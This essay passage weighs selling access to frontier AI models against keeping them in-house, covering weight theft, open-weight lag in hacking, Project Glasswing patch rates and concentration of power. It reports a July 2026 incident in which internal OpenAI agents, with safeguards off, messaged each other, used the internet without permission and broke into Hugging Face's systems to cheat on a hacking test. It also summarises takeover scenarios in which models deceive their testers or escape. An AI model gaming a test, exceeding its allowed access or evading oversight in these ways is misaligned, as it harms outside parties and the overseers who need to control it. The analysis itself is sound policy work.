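AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to be catching up in cybersecurity. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards, because it was worried about the model's hacking ability (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

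A short lag in general ability can hide a longer lag in the abilities that make theft dangerous. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind at hacking. In tests on 41 real flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas GLM-5.2 had not come close on average.

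The past lag may also poorly predict the next one. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results for GLM-5.2 do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. AISI tested only cybersecurity, so the estimates provide little evidence about biology, where defenders need far longer to prepare.

Access may be part of the reason the lag is so short. The Decoder points out that Kimi K3's results fit the accusation that Moonshot distilled American models. Distillation would explain why the model looks strong in general but weak at hacking, where closed models are most guarded. If distillation helps open-weight models keep up, selling access makes a stolen copy less valuable by helping others get something similar. This is a poor defence of access, because it reduces the harm of theft by increasing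 a different harm.

Even so, the lag changes the calculation considerably. In the earlier example, a model serves customers for two years and the risk of theft then returns to 1% a year. Suppose a theft in the first year would do 100 units of harm, and that the harm from a theft either stays the same or halves every year as open-weight models catch up.

| Expected harm from theft over ten years | Harm stays at 100 | Harm halves every year |
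|---|---|---|
| Served for two years | 11.4 | 3.5 |
| Never served | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| **Owed to access** | **1.8** | **1.5** |

Accounting for the decline in harm as a model ages cuts the total harm from theft by more than two thirds, but it barely reduces the part that access adds. This is because access makes theft more likely in the early years, when the model is still ahead of anything people can download. A company deciding whether to sell access to a new model therefore gets little help from the fact that a ten-year-old one is hardly worth guarding.

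It does make the premise about lasting protection easier to satisfy. The developer has to protect the weights roughly until open-weight models can do the same things, and it will not know in advance how long that will take. If open-weight models will match a hacking model within a year, the 18% over ten years greatly overstates the danger. If they take five years to match a model's capability, the developer has to protect the weights for all five, against attackers who are improving.

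The usual reply is that unreleased models are more valuable to steal than the models on sale. AI Frontiers argues that a country that wants to lead, and not just follow closely, has to take internal models soon after training, because waiting for a public release would delay it by months. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the scores on the index earlier with private models, which would make the gap to the best model in existence longer than any of these estimates. This is a strong reason to secure unreleased models but a weaker argument against selling access, because an unreleased model has no customer API through which it could be stolen. Selling access still creates the risk that an intruder breaks into customer-facing servers and moves from there to the unreleased models. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping those models on a separate network.

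Thiergart gives another reason why security would still matter if China caught up completely. Two countries that are level in automated AI research would have much more to gain from sabotaging each other's models, and the victim might never recover its position. AI Frontiers adds that a saboteur would get in by the same routes as a thief. Open-weight models do not reduce that danger. If the altered model were on sale, its customers would be using it too.

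## Whether keeping a model in-house is safer

Developers that withhold a model from customers usually keep using it themselves. The last premise of the argument for access compares selling access to a model with this in-house use, so it can hold even if customers do some harm. Whether it does depends largely on how dangerous in-house use is and whether selling access reduces that danger.

### The case against delaying release

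*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay by a writer for the AI Futures Project, argues that holding models back can do more harm than releasing them. The project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI development might go wrong. The writer mainly fears that an AI system will take control in pursuit of goals nobody intended, or that a few people will use AI to take control for themselves.

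The essay describes AI progress as a loop. A company uses a model in-house for AI research, which produces a stronger model that the company then releases. If the released model can take over and wants to, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it to develop the next model. Since a takeover in this loop would follow a release, it seems natural to test each model just before release and hold back any that fail.

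The writer thinks testing at this point is too late, because the model that did the research has already set its successor's goals. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which has goals its developers never intended. Company and government leaders defer to Agent-5 by December, so a test in 2030, when its descendants wipe out humanity, would be useless.

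A company probably could not keep every unsafe model in-house. Such a model might appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competition would push companies to sell something so useful, and the model might escape or be stolen. Strong weight security helps only with escape and theft. That makes withholding a model more workable, which is a reason against external access.

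Delay also widens the gap between a company's in-house capabilities and what outsiders know about them. The post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* estimates that companies usually announce a new ability roughly three to nine months after developing it. It predicts that only a few teams, the leadership and security staff will know about the most advanced systems during that time. If AI is speeding up AI research, systems could advance a great deal in nine months. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that governments may then fail to recognise new weapons or cyber threats in time to respond.

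A wide gap also concentrates power, because the company has abilities that its competitors, critics and government lack. Early release would give outsiders comparable tools for uses such as safety research and coordinating with one another. The writer thinks serving only a few selected partners, as Project Glasswing does, loses most of these benefits, because wide use teaches the public what AI can do and reveals abilities a small group might miss.

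Mythos is the essay's main example. Anthropic began using the first version in-house on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The writer tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because models at its level of capability pose little risk of a global catastrophe.

### What early release would cost

The writer concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term, but thinks the effect is unclear in the medium term and probably bad in the long term, when the worst misuse may involve technologies not yet invented. A society that had adapted to each model as it arrived would be better prepared for those. Keeping public models far behind internal ones might still give defenders the largest advantage, but a company would have to give up a lot of revenue and stay disciplined for years. If it then released a much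 stronger model, people would have had little chance to adjust.

Early release would also help rivals do AI research, either by automating their work or by letting them distill the model. The writer calls this plausibly the biggest downside, since dangerous models would arrive sooner and the leader would have a smaller advantage, and so less time to spend on safety.

Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, which could reduce this drawback but would also reduce the benefit of access. If a company's dangerous advantage comes from automating AI research, customers who can't use the model for that don't catch up in the area that matters most. Filters may also stop some of the outside safety research hoped for in the essay.

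The essay concludes that companies and governments shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and in-house use. If a model is nearly able to automate AI research, the writer would prefer companies to release it before using it in-house for that research. The writer is far from confident, and accepts that delaying release might be a useful first step towards a wider slowdown.

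The condition leaves open a better alternative than selling a model or racing ahead with it in private. Five members of the AI Futures Project described one in August in *How to pace the US frontier*. Their first option is a government-mandated pause on improving the most capable models, including internal ones. They think the US government could already impose it with little setup time. Under such a pause, the company could not use a withheld model to build a stronger one, so most of the essay's objection to withholding would no longer apply.

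### What Glasswing's delay bought

People who favour delay want defenders to have time to repair their software before attackers get an equally good tool, which was also the aim of Project Glasswing. Early results were impressive where companies could fix their own products. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

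Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of the flaws that Mythos and other Claude models have found in it.

| Open-source flaws | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
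| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

By Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, gives a lower figure of 217, only 15 more than in early September. VulnCheck counted flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which withholds details until a disclosure period ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines its higher figure as patches that landed after it sent a report, so the ledger probably misses some repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own software.

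The main shortage is of people to check findings and design patches. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. In October, Anthropic said it was still limited by how many findings people could check, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It had already sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving volunteers to check them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of the project's 34 published reports from Anthropic, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity flaws.

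There have been 629 patches in the seven months since Glasswing began, or about 90 a month. As a crude estimate, maintainers working at that rate would need another four years to patch the flaws already reported. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, so attackers would have a comparable tool long before then. Patching may speed up, and maintainers can fix the worst flaws first, but delaying attackers' access by a few months mainly helps organisations that can repair software quickly.

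Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product also used Opus 4.7, a somewhat weaker but publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks this patching went faster than the open-source work largely because companies were fixing their own code. Broad access helps such companies, but volunteer maintainers mostly need more people or better tools for checking reports and writing patches.

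It is hard to tell how many attacks the delay prevented. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Maintainers may have fixed the rest in time, or attackers may have had little interest in them.

### Why biology is a better reason for delay

Software companies can send out a patch overnight, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute, and it can't help people who have already died. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, but says public release looks good unless one focuses narrowly on human misuse over weeks or months.

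The concern about misuse includes long-term harm. Release might raise the risk for only a few months, but one engineered pandemic in those months could kill millions of people and affect societies for decades. It could also lead governments to make hurried decisions about AI, which would undermine the better-prepared society that early release is meant to produce.

A hypothetical example shows why people still disagree. Suppose early release adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, or 20,000 expected deaths. If an AI takeover would kill all eight billion people, early release would offset those deaths if it reduced the chance of takeover by just 1 in 400,000. Someone who is confident that release helps society prepare will find that easy to believe. But nobody can measure such a small effect, and because early release also speeds up rivals' research, nobody can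 be sure whether it lowers or raises the chance of takeover.

Developers can avoid part of this choice by blocking requests about dangerous biology while selling access to the model's other capabilities. According to the essay, such refusals do little harm to defenders, unlike filters on hacking. This makes early release much easier to justify if the filters work against the people most able to make a weapon. Anthropic's experience with state-linked scientists suggests that the filters don't yet stop such people reliably.

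### When a withheld model broke into another company

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that a model can harm outsiders without being released. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. A test version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the version already on public sale, also took part. Nobody told either model to attack Hugging Face. They did so to cheat on a hacking test.

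OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together give the sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitor raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and takes it offline |
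| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert about its own systems and finds the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with its public models. OpenAI later added that its agents had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew the source. Once it knew, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

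OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It says the monitoring it uses on its products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. In this case, the models available to customers had better protection than the one OpenAI kept in-house. Controlling the weights let OpenAI shut down the research model and lock away its copies, but only after the damage was done.

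The incident is good evidence that in-house use is not a safe baseline. It is weaker evidence for selling access, because a developer has to test a model's hacking ability before responsibly selling access to it. Companies that sell access therefore run much the same tests as those that don't, so most of this risk exists either way. Releasing GPT-5.6 did not prevent the incident or alert the public to the research model.

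Outsiders learned more from an inspection. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the models had done. Redwood Research says that OpenAI did not pay them, and that they left out the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own response. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers concluded better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. If the public needs to know about dangerous models that companies never sell, inspection rights would help more than customer accounts.

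The incident also showed that in-house use can cause direct harm. This complicates the essay's warning, made a few weeks earlier, that holding developers liable for harm would delay public release without affecting in-house use. That warning rested on the assumption that in-house use causes no direct harm. A liability law that covered such incidents could also make companies more careful with the models they withhold.

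### Access for defenders

Delangue concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company's experience supports a narrower claim. Its staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack, which took hours instead of the usual days. The filters on commercial APIs blocked this work, so the staff ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the data from leaving the company.

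The access that any customer can buy wasn't enough for Hugging Face during the incident. OpenAI added the company to its programme for vetted defenders afterwards, when most of the urgent work was over. Defenders therefore need approval before an attack or, as Hugging Face advises, a capable model ready to run on their own servers. An ordinary public API is useful for checking one's own code, as the Claude Security figures show, but it may be inadequate in an emergency.

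Defenders who can't get approval will turn to open-weight models, so strict filters on closed models increase demand for models that no developer can monitor. Hugging Face did not think this was a reason to abandon safeguards, but it does make delays in approval more harmful to defenders, who have to work with weaker tools while they wait.

### Leaders and governments

Weight security stops people from taking a model without permission, but it doesn't prevent misuse by people who have permission or can give it to themselves. A chief executive who wanted to spy on critics or influence an election could use the model on the company's own servers. Requiring several people to approve any copying of the weights would not prevent this, because nothing would need to be copied.

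A company's leaders can bypass the filters on its public API by using the model in-house. Refusals trained into the model might hinder them, but the company can make a version without those refusals, as OpenAI partly did for its July tests. Employees with access to such a version could misuse it for what METR calls "ideological or practical reasons". METR adds that most people probably would not want a few individuals to decide how to use such powerful systems.

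A government that took control of the company would gain the same authority. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how this might happen in the United States. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Efforts to secure weights could also lead to more government control. RAND concluded that companies may be unable to protect weights from determined states without government help, and a government that provides the protection may want a say in how the company uses the model. The strongest weight security may therefore come with more control by a government that weight security can't restrain.

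Selling access offers some protection against this concentration of power. Opposition parties, journalists and rival companies could use similar models, and the developer would find it harder to hide a sudden gap between public and in-house abilities. But the developer can see what customers do and cut them off, as happened to everyone using Fable 5 in June. Acharya and Delaney observe in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies use their most powerful systems for months before releasing them, so customers usually have the second-best model. Publishing the weights would spread power further, but the developer would lose all control over misuse.

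Other measures address leaders more directly. A company could keep records of in-house use that executives can't alter, require independent approval for the riskiest uses, and let outside auditors inspect both. METR recommends much stronger protection for whistleblowers and published policies on how companies develop and use models they don't sell. Toh (2026) similarly argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky in-house use. A company could adopt all of these measures whether or not it sold access.

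### Benefits that do not depend on secure weights

If external access makes in-house use less dangerous, the formula for the added risk of access should subtract that reduction. Suppose that in-house use of a model would do 50 units of expected harm, through the company's leaders, its staff or the model's own actions. Most of that harm doesn't affect the comparison, because the company uses the model in-house whether or not it has customers. But if selling access reduces the harm by a tenth, the added risk of access falls by 5 units. The earlier example, with its invented figures for misuse and theft, then changes as follows.

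| | Weaker security | Stronger security |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk of access in the earlier example | 7 | 5.2 |
| In-house harm that access prevents | 5 | 5 |
| **Added risk after subtracting it** | **2** | **0.2** |

Better security reduces the added risk by 1.8 units, as before. The 5-unit benefit is the same in both columns because it comes from people using the model to learn about it, study it and compete with its developer, which they can do however well the developer guards the weights. If this benefit is real, a developer with mediocre security can claim it too. A company that sells access to prevent a concentration of power is therefore making a separate argument, which its strong weight security doesn't support.

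The 5 units are also the least certain figure in the table. If access prevented a fifth of the in-house harm, it would save 10 units, which would outweigh all the misuse and theft it adds in either column. If it mainly helped rivals build dangerous models sooner, the figure would be negative. To support a positive figure, a developer would have to show that selling access makes in-house use safer, for example by letting outsiders discover a problem before the company uses the model to build its successor.
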